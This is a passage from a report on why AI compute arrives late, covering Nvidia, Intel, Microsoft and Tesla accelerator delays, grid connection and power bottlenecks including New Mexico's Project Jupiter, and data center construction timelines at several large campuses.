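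These materials expand by different amounts as they warm up. Silicon grows by about 3 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and organic packaging materials by roughly 15 millionths. If a 5-centimeter length of each warms by 100 degrees, the silicon grows by about 15 micrometers and the organic material by about 75. The 60-micrometer difference is larger than the spacing of the package's finest connections, so the package can warp and connections can fail.

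Patel and colleagues reported rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top few wiring layers of the chip. The rumors fit Nvidia's admission that it changed a mask, and such a redesign would explain why the correction took only months. They also found that TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity and was still converting older packaging lines, so Blackwell would have been scarce even without the fault.

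Blackwell came out in early December 2024, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs*. It brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January, well above the "several billion" Nvidia had forecast in August. So the ramp was about one quarter later than Huang had said in May. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Nvidia's earlier plans had promised the chip only for the second half of 2024, a target it met.

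Nvidia also said in August that it had shipped customer samples in the second quarter. If samples count as shipments, it met the first of Huang's three dates as well.

### The trouble with the rack

Nvidia's main product that year was the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. It drew about 125 kilowatts, but most data centers were built for 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack, so many owners had to redesign their buildings.

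Suppliers originally scheduled the racks for early November 2024. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported that the date moved to January because of the chip fault, then to the first week of December. That would have been a one-month delay, but by November the racks were overheating. Nvidia asked suppliers for several design changes, according to Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information.

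Some customers had received early units by then. *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (Reuters, January 2025) said that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their rack orders, which had been worth at least $10 billion each. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in Phoenix for OpenAI, but OpenAI asked for the older Hopper chips instead.

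Shipments of Nvidia's GB200 racks began only at the end of March 2025, according to *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times). Suppliers had spent months on overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between the chips. One analyst said Nvidia had not given them enough time to prepare.

So the racks started shipping in quantity nearly five months after the suppliers' original date, or three months if counted from the end of 2024. The fixed chip had been available for most of that time. Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips in simpler eight-GPU servers, and it generally records a sale when it ships to a server maker, whether or not a data center is running the machine. This is how Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell before the racks shipped in quantity. For the same reason, Nvidia's revenue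 is an early measure of the compute in use and somewhat overstates it.

Nvidia took fewer risks with the next version, Blackwell Ultra, which was due in the second half of 2025. It had planned a new board but went back to the GB200's after suppliers had trouble installing the new one. As a result, customers could not replace faulty GPUs individually. Blackwell Ultra arrived on time, although Tom's Hardware reported that GB200 racks were still leaking coolant that summer.

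### Vera Rubin

Nvidia promised Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI accelerators, for the second half of 2026. By June 2026 some doubted the date, but server suppliers expected production to rise from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, received an early rack in June, and production shipments began in August.

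The suppliers were right. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reported that Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It also reported that large cloud companies had their systems running in about a month, half as long as Grace Blackwell had taken. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that racks were running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

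Nvidia calls Vera Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, as it did with Blackwell's. That is true in dollars, but Vera Rubin made up only about 17% of Nvidia's revenue in its first quarter of sales, compared with 28% for Blackwell, because Nvidia had grown so much in between.

By early December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs (박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Nvidia said in May 2025 that large cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 Blackwell racks a week on average. The two figures may not count the same thing, but they suggest that Vera Rubin's volume is still far below Blackwell's.

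A likely reason Vera Rubin went better than Blackwell is that Nvidia kept the 72-GPU liquid-cooled format, which its suppliers had by then been building for more than a year, and that TSMC had learned to make the new packaging in volume. The number of new parts doesn't explain the difference, because Vera Rubin combined six new chips and Blackwell seven. Vera Rubin also used a newer manufacturing process and a new type of memory.

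If so, the next big rack redesign is riskier. Nvidia plans a much denser rack, called Kyber, for Rubin Ultra, the improved version of Rubin due in 2027. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted in July 2026 that Nvidia had said its roadmap was intact but had not addressed rumors that Kyber had moved to 2028. Nvidia said again in November that the roadmap was on track.

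### Aurora and Intel's cancelled GPUs

Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, had the longest delay of any project in this section. In 2015, Intel and the American government promised it for 2018, with an Intel chip called Knights Hill that depended on the 10-nanometer process. Intel cancelled Knights Hill in 2017. The government then ordered a far more powerful Aurora for 2021, intended to be the first American machine to perform a billion billion calculations a second (an exaflop).

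The new design relied on Ponte Vecchio, a GPU that Intel assembled from 47 pieces of silicon. Intel planned to make the main computing pieces on its own 7-nanometer process. When that process slipped in 2020, Intel moved them to TSMC. Aurora also needed the Sapphire Rapids processor, which went through a dozen steppings and was late too.

Workers installed the last of Aurora's hardware in June 2023. The machine passed one exaflop in May 2024 and opened to researchers in January 2025, about three years after the revised target of the end of 2021 and six after the original target of the end of 2018. The laboratory got more than five times the computing power Intel had promised in 2015, but another American machine, Frontier, had already reached one exaflop in 2022 using AMD's chips.

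None of Ponte Vecchio's planned successors reached customers. Intel announced Rialto Bridge in May 2022, promised samples for mid-2023, and cancelled it in March 2023. It had announced Falcon Shores in early 2022 as a combined processor and GPU due in 2024. Intel moved the date to 2025, dropped the processor, and in January 2025 decided to use the chip only for internal testing. It said it would concentrate on the next design, Jaguar Shores.

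### Microsoft and Tesla

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. It did not publish a date for the second, Maia 200, but The Information reported in June 2025 that mass production had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. The Information attributed the delay to late design changes, some requested by OpenAI, as well as a staff shortage and many departures. Microsoft put the chip into service in January 2026.

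In 2021, Tesla presented Dojo, a supercomputer built around its own chip to train the software that drives its cars. In 2022, it promised the first full system for early 2023, but production didn't start until that July. In July 2025, Elon Musk said the second version would be running at scale in 2026. Within weeks he had disbanded the team, and he called Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla turned to outside suppliers for training and moved its chip designers to the processors for its cars and robots. In January 2026, Musk said work on a third version would resume.

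### Experienced and newer chip designers

This table lists a selection of well-documented accelerators. As in the earlier tables, each slip starts at the end of the promised period.

| Accelerator | First promised date | First shipment or use | Volume shipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, chip | Ramp in August–October 2024 | December 2024 | By January 2025 | About three months late |
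| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, rack | Fourth quarter of 2024 | By November 2024, early units | Second quarter of 2025 | Three to five months late |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | July 2025 | Autumn 2025 | On time |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Second half of 2026 | August 2026 | Autumn 2026, still rising | On time |
| AMD MI300X | Fourth quarter of 2023 | December 2023 | Early 2024 | On time |
| AMD MI350 | 2025 | June 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | On time |
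| Google Trillium TPU | 2024 | October 2024 | December 2024 | On time |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 | On time |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | December 2024 | 2025 | On time |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Late 2024 | On time |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2025, as reported | January 2026 | 2026 | Late, reportedly by six months or more |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 2021 | Late 2022 | 2023 | One to two years late |
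| Tesla Dojo, first version | Early 2023 | July 2023, start of production | Unclear | Several months late |
| Intel Rialto Bridge | Mid-2023, samples | None | None | Cancelled |
| Intel Falcon Shores | 2024 | None | None | Cancelled |
| Tesla Dojo 2 | 2026 | None | None | Cancelled |

Eight of the sixteen entries were on time, five were late and three never shipped. Six of the eight entries from Nvidia, AMD and Google were on time, and the two late ones are both parts of Blackwell. Only two of the eight entries from the other four companies were on time.

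The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Google announced Trillium and Ironwood about seven months before customers could use them, when it must already have had working chips, while Intel announced Falcon Shores more than two years ahead. A release date is much easier to keep once the chip works. Companies that design chips for their own use can also hide delays, and Maia 200 is on the list only because someone told a reporter about its delay.

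Inexperience doesn't fully explain the delays either. Ponte Vecchio, Intel's most ambitious GPU, was late even though Intel had decades of experience making processors. Google designed its first TPU and had it running in its data centers within 15 months. That chip was far simpler than Ponte Vecchio, with an older process and no stacked memory, which suggests that a new team can deliver quickly if it keeps the design simple.

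Cancellations also have a commercial cause. Nvidia now releases a new or improved product every year, so a chip that arrives a year late has to compete with a better Nvidia product than its designers had planned for. A company that designed the chip for its own data centers may then find it cheaper to cancel it and buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has no such alternative, so it absorbed the $908 million write-down and fixed Blackwell.

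### Why a late chip may not reduce compute

When Blackwell was late, Nvidia sold more Hopper chips. Its data center revenue rose from $26.3 billion in the quarter ending July 2024 to $35.6 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, when Blackwell still made up less than a third of the company's sales.

How much compute buyers lose by taking Hopper chips instead of Blackwell depends on what is scarce. Both use versions of the same TSMC process, and a Blackwell GPU contains two dies, each about the size of Hopper's one. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Blackwell's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 petaflops (million billion calculations a second) and Hopper's H100 about 0.99. Two H100s need about as much silicon as one B200 and provide 88% of its peak speed, so if wafers are the limit, buyers lose only 12% of the compute.

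They lose more if electricity is the limit. The Blackwell B200 draws about 1,000 watts and the Hopper H100 about 700, so a data center with a fixed power supply would get about 37% less compute from Hopper, counting only the chips' own power use. Blackwell's advantage is larger for AI models that can run on less precise arithmetic.

Some buyers can't switch. Argonne had designed Aurora around Intel's chips, so it had to wait for them. Switching also requires the manufacturer to have spare capacity for the older product. In 2024, TSMC still had packaging lines that suited Hopper but not the main Blackwell design, which made it easier to produce more Hopper chips.

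There was much less spare computing capacity in late 2026. Observer reported that customers were renewing contracts for old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, which shows that these chips were still useful but also that few were idle. A long delay to Vera Rubin would therefore have been harder to make up for than Blackwell's was.

A shortage of packaging or memory is different because it limits every design at once. A Rubin GPU uses eight stacks of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, so a rack of 72 GPUs needs 576 stacks, and a thousand racks a month need 576,000. If the memory makers fell 100,000 stacks short in a month, Nvidia could build 12,500 fewer Rubin GPUs. AMD, Google and Amazon couldn't fill the gap, because their accelerators use high-bandwidth memory from the same three suppliers.

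Nvidia has tried to protect itself from shortages by ordering early. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and it said the latest increase was mostly to buy memory over several years. These contracts help suppliers pay for new factories, but until those factories open, the contracts mainly determine which companies face shortages.

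When memory is scarce, one company's delay can help its rivals. If Kyber slips to 2028, Nvidia could use the memory planned for it to build more of its existing rack models, or suppliers could sell some of that memory to other chip designers. Either change would take time, because each accelerator is designed for a particular type of memory and package, but much of the planned compute would still get built.

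## Getting power to the site

A large data center in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, and up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia. Many owners therefore plan to generate their own electricity, but turbines, fuel cells, gas pipelines and air permits can be late too. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, has buildings that are still without power.

### How a large user gets connected

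The owner first sends the local utility a load request, giving the site's location, how many megawatts it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. Engineers at the utility, and often at the regional grid operator, then study whether the grid can meet that demand.

The main test is whether everyone would still have power if any one line or transformer failed. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 megawatts, supply a town that uses 450. Together they can carry 1,200 megawatts, but the safe limit is 600 because one line may have to carry the full load. A 300-megawatt data center would raise demand to 750, so the utility would have to build a third line or strengthen the existing two.

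The study lists the upgrades needed and their cost. The owner and the utility then sign an agreement on who pays, which often also commits the owner to buy a minimum amount of power for years. The utility upgrades the lines, and either it or the owner builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. After tests, the utility turns on power to the site, usually in stages.

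Grid connection studies pile up when many requests arrive at once. Each study assumes that the projects ahead of it in the queue will proceed, so engineers may have to redo it if one drops out. A new high-voltage line often takes five to ten years, much of it spent on getting permits and land.

Electrical equipment also takes a long time to arrive. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a large power transformer, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Switchgear, which turns circuits on and off and disconnects them when there is a fault, can take a year or more. A utility can save time by ordering equipment before the studies are finished, but somebody has to pay for it if the project is canceled.

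The total wait depends heavily on the place:

- **Northern Virginia** has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The utility there, Dominion Energy, said in 2024 that new sites above 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years.
- **Central Ohio** ran out of transmission capacity. AEP Ohio stopped making new agreements with data centers in March 2023 and did not resume until it had new rules in mid-2025.
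- **Santa Clara, California**, had two finished data centers of nearly 50 megawatts each standing without power in late 2025. The city's utility expected to complete its upgrades in 2028.

There is no reliable national average for how long large users wait for a grid connection, because utilities handle their requests under different rules. The best-known national figures, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, are for power plants connecting to the grid to sell electricity. A typical plant that opened in 2023 did so about five years after its connection request, compared with less than two years for one that opened in 2008.

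Data centers and power plants wait in separate queues, though news reports sometimes use the power plant figures for data centers. A data center has to join the generators' queue only if it will also sell power. Delays there can still affect it, since a region that can't add power plants will eventually struggle to supply new users.

### Why the queue is not a forecast

In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that data centers made up over 87% of the requested total. It also reports that large-user requests across the United States had passed a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), about twice the level of December 2025. The country's record peak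 demand is about three-quarters of a terawatt.

Most of these data centers will never be built. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site may request power in four places and build wherever the request is approved first, which adds 2,000 megawatts to the queues for 500 megawatts of real demand. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce several projects in parallel for this reason. Other developers have neither a customer nor financing and hope to sell the site once it has a place in the queue.

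Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 gigawatts of the Texas requests as "phantom" demand. That would leave about 46 gigawatts of data centers, more than half the state's record peak demand. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts and has an interest in making cruder counts look unreliable. But comparing the requests with peak demand supports them, since Texas could not supply 410 gigawatts in the next few years even if every developer were serious.

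Texas tried to filter out weak requests with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. The law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. They also have to accept that the grid operator can cut their supply in an emergency.

The fee is tiny for a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars, so the requirements to prove site control and disclose duplicates probably do more to discourage speculative filings. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that these filings began to slow. But ERCOT's total was a little over 200 gigawatts in late 2025, so it roughly doubled in the months after the law passed. This is an early test of the law, because state regulators needed time to write the detailed rules.

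AEP Ohio used a stricter filter, requiring new data centers to spend up to 12 years paying for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they used less. Requests there fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Few of the developers who left were willing to pay for a connection they might not use, though they may have had real plans elsewhere.

### Ways around the queue

An owner who can't wait for the grid has several options, and each has a bottleneck of its own.

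**Gas turbines and engines.** Large turbines are efficient but scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three main suppliers, expected to have orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts by the end of 2025 and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years unless an earlier customer gave up its place. Smaller turbines and piston engines usually arrive sooner but tend to burn more fuel per unit of electricity. xAI used mobile turbines to start its first Colossus site before the site had a full grid connection. Any of these machines may need an air permit, and a large site needs a gas pipeline.

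**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that causes smog. They come in small units that a crew can install quickly. Bloom Energy, the leading American supplier, planned in 2025 to double its yearly output to 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so one very large campus could use more than a year's production. Fuel cells still need gas and, at this scale, an air permit.

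**Batteries.** A battery can supply a site for a few hours when the grid is strained, which may let the owner connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. It can't replace a power plant, because something has to recharge it.

**Flexible demand.** In the example of the two lines, the data center could connect without a third line if it promised to cut its use by 150 megawatts whenever one failed. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum possible yearly consumption. The estimate covered the supply of power but left out local limits on transmission lines. Data center owners also dislike leaving expensive chips idle. Oracle said in June 2026 that its GPUs were in use 97.5% of the time, according to Moomoo's machine-generated transcript, *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference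 call*.

A former factory, power station or bitcoin mine may already have a substation and a right to draw power. But few such sites exist, most are too small for the biggest campuses, and the owner still has to build a data center or convert the existing buildings into one.

According to Latitude Media, the research firm Sightline Climate found that only 3% of the large data centers due in 2026 planned to use on-site power alone, while more than half planned to connect to the grid. A quarter had not disclosed a power source. Several of the largest campuses will combine grid and on-site power.

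### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus in Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, and Oracle will lease it for 18 years to provide computing for OpenAI, according to Cleanview. Construction began in September 2025. The original plan was to run the whole campus without a grid connection, so it could not operate until its power plant had an air permit and a gas pipeline.

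The public schedule called for operations to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. In November 2025, the developers applied to the New Mexico Environment Department for permits for two gas-fired plants, East and West. A plant that can emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a longer review. The developers proposed capping annual nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West. Counted as a single plant, the two would have had a combined cap of 498.87 tons, far over the threshold.

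In December, the department found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, according to filings cited by Knuhtsen and colleagues. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, it ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July. The developers had not secured their turbines either. The West application listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

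On 27 April, the developers withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead. Oracle (2026) announced that it would install up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom cells in place of the gas turbines and diesel generators. The switch avoided the turbine shortage and cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year, but it required a new permit review.

The department scheduled the hearing for that review for 19 October and then moved it up to 14 September, according to Bowling (2026), in *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*. In August, the state's Supreme Court halted the process while it considered an environmental group's challenge. KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) reported that the court rejected the challenge in September, but by then the hearing officer had stepped down after opponents accused him of bias.

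In mid-October, Oracle changed the design again and said this would cut annual greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, from 8.8 million tons to 5.7 million. The day before, an opponent had asked the hearing officer to dismiss the case. Her motion cited emails in which the department's lawyer questioned the assumptions behind the pollution modeling (KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026)).

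The cut seems to come from running the plant less rather than from cleaner equipment. Under the new design, the site would use 1,600 of its 2,462 megawatts of fuel cells, 35% below their full capacity. An off-grid site needs spare cells for repairs and breakdowns, but 862 megawatts is a large reserve, and opponents have asked why Oracle would build it.

The department's lawyers called the revised application "not ready for primetime". On 3 November, the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing, then scheduled to start on 7 December. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) noted that this was the developers' first request for a delay. *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* (Ashraf) cites a Bloomberg report that the developers gave up their right to a decision by 23 November because the department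 might otherwise have refused the permit.

**The pipeline** has had its own delays. It is less than 18 miles long and would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to generate about 2.4 gigawatts at 50% efficiency. Its owner, Transwestern, had agreed to have it running by 15 August 2026. In January, Transwestern asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval under a fast-track procedure.

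In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross 0.63 miles of state land, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). On 13 April, FERC's staff objected that the application lacked a state review of historic sites, and gave Transwestern 30 days to fix this. KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026) reported that the state office responsible for the review received the request only on 14 April and had 30 days to respond.

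The federal Bureau of Land Management moved much faster, approving 16 miles of the route after a 14-day review that would normally take a year (KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026)). But the pipeline lost access to the fast procedure because one document was missing. The 30 days ran out, and FERC began a full review in mid-May.

In August, Transwestern's parent company delayed the pipeline to February 2027, while Oracle said the project "remains on schedule" (KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026)). FERC's staff later concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects (WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*). New Mexico's attorney general replied in October that the staff should have counted the data center's emissions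 too. In November, FERC approved five other gas projects but not this pipeline (BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*).

This is how the main dates had moved by early December 2026:

| Step | First date | Latest date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit decision | April 2026 | No date, probably 2027 |
| On-site power plant | Not public | Construction had not begun by mid-October 2026 |
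| Gas pipeline in service | August 2026 | February 2027 at the earliest, if FERC approves it |
| Data center in operation | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First half of 2027 (Oracle, June 2026) or 2029 (SemiAnalysis, June 2026) |

Cleanview saw no vertical construction at Project Jupiter in April, but by November the site had finished buildings without electricity. State law lets the developers build the data center, but not the power plant, without the air permit. In October, Gentin (2026) found that work on the plant had not started (*Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

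Oracle now looks very unlikely to meet its forecast of the first half of 2027. It would need the permit, the pipeline and at least part of the plant within about seven months. It promised only that delivery would begin by then, and fuel cells are quick to install, so a small first block could follow within months of a permit. But the department has given no date for its decision, and New Mexico's next governor, Deb Haaland, has said that on her first day in office she will sign an order pausing large data center development.

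The SemiAnalysis estimate of 2029 is less certain than it looked in June. It rested mainly on the pipeline, and Knuhtsen and colleagues stressed that Transwestern had found no workable route around state land. Since then, FERC's staff has reviewed the pipeline favorably. If FERC grants a certificate, Transwestern can probably take the state land through the courts, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that pipeline companies can do this. However, the air permit looks less likely than it did in June. First power in late 2027 or 2028 seems more likely than either company's date, though a refused air permit would make 2029 plausible again.

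Oracle now also wants to connect the campus to El Paso Electric's grid for testing, emergency backup and the last stages of construction. In return, it has offered the utility's customers in New Mexico bill credits of $55 million a year for three years and $25 million a year for the next 15, or $540 million in all. County commissioners are due to vote on 8 December, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). The link might let technicians test the machines earlier, but it would not supply the campus in normal operation.

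### How often power is the cause

There is no good count of how many late data centers were waiting for power. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports Sightline's forecast that 30 to 50% of 2026 projects would be late and links the delays to power and grid equipment. Latitude Media, describing the same research, also lists local opposition as a cause. Neither gives the share of delays due to each cause.

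The cases Knuhtsen and colleagues examine in detail suggest that power is one common cause of delay among several. They describe three serious projects that ran late, and only Jupiter was late mainly because it was waiting for its power supply. A Nebius site in New Jersey was delayed by late deliveries and slow installation of cooling equipment. Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, had trouble with permits, weather and a redesign. Three cases chosen to make an argument can't reliably show what share of delays power causes, but they show that a project with power can still run late.

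Power sometimes arrives before the data center is ready. Oracle said in June that 115 megawatts were already available at its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, more than a month early, though delivery to the customer would not begin until 2027.

Executives' remarks are also hard to sort by cause. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. Either a late building or a late power connection would cause that, so the remark does not prove a power shortage, though people often quote it as proof.

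Counting late projects also understates how much power limits new compute. If a utility quotes seven years and connects the site in seven years, the project counts as on time, even though the owner might have built the data center in two. An owner who knows the power will be late can also start construction later to avoid having an empty building. Power may therefore limit how much capacity companies can promise more often than it makes them miss a promised date.

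## Building the data center

Builders can put up the shell of a large data center in months, but installing and testing its electrical and cooling equipment usually takes longer and determines when it opens. At a Nebius site in New Jersey, the first 50 megawatts were four to five months late. OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, probably finished about four months late. xAI opened its first Colossus site about a year early by using an existing building and temporary power.

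### From bare land to running chips

A developer first needs land with room for a substation and a local government that accepts the project. It then applies for zoning approval, building permits and usually an air permit, because even a grid-connected site has diesel generators for emergencies. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying the land to handing over the data center, so these early steps can last longer than construction.

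Crews first clear and level the ground. They then pour the foundations, lift a steel frame or concrete panels into place and close the roof. The finished shell is much like a large warehouse, made of a few kinds of parts repeated many times. Factories can make most of these parts while crews prepare the ground. The shell is also the part of the data center that outsiders can see in news photographs and satellite images.

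The electrical and cooling equipment comes next. Power flows from the substation through switchgear and smaller transformers to the racks. If the power fails, batteries keep the computers running until the generators start. Pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and pipes carry the heat to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines on the roof or beside the building.

This work is slow because so many parts depend on each other. A crew can hang wall panels as they arrive, but it can't test a cooling loop until all the pumps and pipes are installed and the pumps have power. Electricians and pipefitters also need to work in the same crowded spaces at the same time.

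The fourth building at Abilene shows how long a data center can take to start running after it gets its roof. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the building had a roof by late September 2025 and about 80% of its chillers by mid-January 2026. It looked complete from above in late March. But according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied in late April that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI moved its estimate of when the third and fourth would start running from 1 April to late May, at least eight months after the fourth got its roof.

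Before the chips arrive, technicians flush the pipes, because debris can block the narrow channels in the cooling plates. They connect heaters that draw as much power as the computers will, then cut the main supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. If something fails, crews may have to reopen finished work.

Installers then connect the racks to power, coolant and the network, and run test jobs to find faulty parts. Customers can start using the first racks before the last ones are installed. In Abilene's first building, racks began to arrive in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all of the roughly 50,000 GPUs were running about three months later.

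### How long the largest sites take

Epoch AI has the best public measurements of build times for very large sites. It counts from the first land clearing or construction it finds in satellite images and permits until the whole site, including cooling, can draw one gigawatt. It estimates that capacity from company statements, permits, and the number and size of the chillers. The chillers' true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate.

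The count leaves out the time spent finding land and getting permits. Its end date is approximate, because a site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time a new image or filing shows that it has passed 1 gigawatt.

When Epoch AI published its range of 1 to 3.6 years in November 2025, none of the five sites closest to one gigawatt had reached that capacity. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second site in the Memphis area. Epoch AI (2025) was more cautious in that month's newsletter, writing that build times "can be 2 years or less".

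Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach one gigawatt in January 2026. It reached that level in March, according to Cleanview's own satellite analysis in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach one gigawatt in July 2026. Six buildings draw about 880 megawatts at 147 megawatts each, the figure Epoch AI considers most reliable, so the campus needed a seventh to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI now estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November, four months later than forecast and 29 months after land clearing began. Epoch AI made its forecasts for both sites when construction was well advanced, and both forecast dates were still too early, but two sites are too few to show a general bias.

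### Four sites

The table gives the first public date for each milestone. It leaves out the Denton site because Core Scientific's promises covered several sites at once.

| Site and milestone | Promised date | Date reached | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, 25 megawatts | July 2025 | October 2025 | About three months |
| Nebius, 50 megawatts | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | Four to five months |
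| Nebius, 100 megawatts | End of 2025 | After January 2026 | At least a month |
| Abilene, first two buildings energized | 2025 | First half of 2025, by the builder's account | None |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | About November 2026, estimated | About four months |
| Colossus, 100,000 GPUs | Autumn 2025 | September 2024 | None, about a year early |

**Nebius's New Jersey data center** will be used by Microsoft, which is renting AI computing power from Nebius. The site's developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in about four months of construction by using factory-made parts, including concrete panels.

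The shell went up very quickly, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. Fitting the cooling and electrical equipment then took longer than planned. In September an executive said the full 50 megawatts were about to be ready, but satellite images showed chillers for only 25. Workers were still installing a second set of chillers on 15 December, when the site should have had close to 100 megawatts but had about 25.

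These figures are estimates based on the equipment visible on the roof, so the number of computers in use may have been lower. The first 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast by industry standards. Nebius was late mainly because its four-month target was never realistic.

Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, agreed to provide data centers for CoreWeave. In late 2024 it told investors that it would begin delivering them by mid-2025. A quarter later, it had added 70 megawatts to its plan for Denton, Texas, and set a target of 250 megawatts for CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It also reported permitting problems, which it said it had solved, and a redesign caused by changes to Nvidia's GB200 racks.

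In mid-2025, the company blamed weather and construction and moved more of the work to the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer exploded. Their satellite image from 29 October showed several Denton buildings without chillers, and they concluded that Core Scientific would miss its target for the year. In November, CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast and blamed a developer that was behind schedule.

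Core Scientific gave a different reason for delay almost every time it revised the plan. Those reasons could all be true, because one problem can easily lead to another. A redesign means new equipment orders, for example, and late equipment can push outdoor work into a season with worse weather.

**Abilene.** Crusoe, another former bitcoin miner, builds the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In July 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a first phase of 200 megawatts, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it would have power in 2025. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) narrowed the date to the first half of that year and promised six more buildings by mid-2026.

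Crusoe (2026) says it energized the first two buildings less than a year after construction began in June 2024, which would meet both promises. But Epoch AI estimates that the first building was not fully operating until late September 2025, and the second not until late December. Anyone who read "energized" as "running" would have expected the computers three to six months too early.

The other six buildings were late. Cleanview found building permits that listed March 2026 for the third and fourth, but Crusoe had not brought them online by June. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* still gave a date of mid-2026 for all six. Later that month, an Associated Press report in WTOP's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) gave the end of the year.

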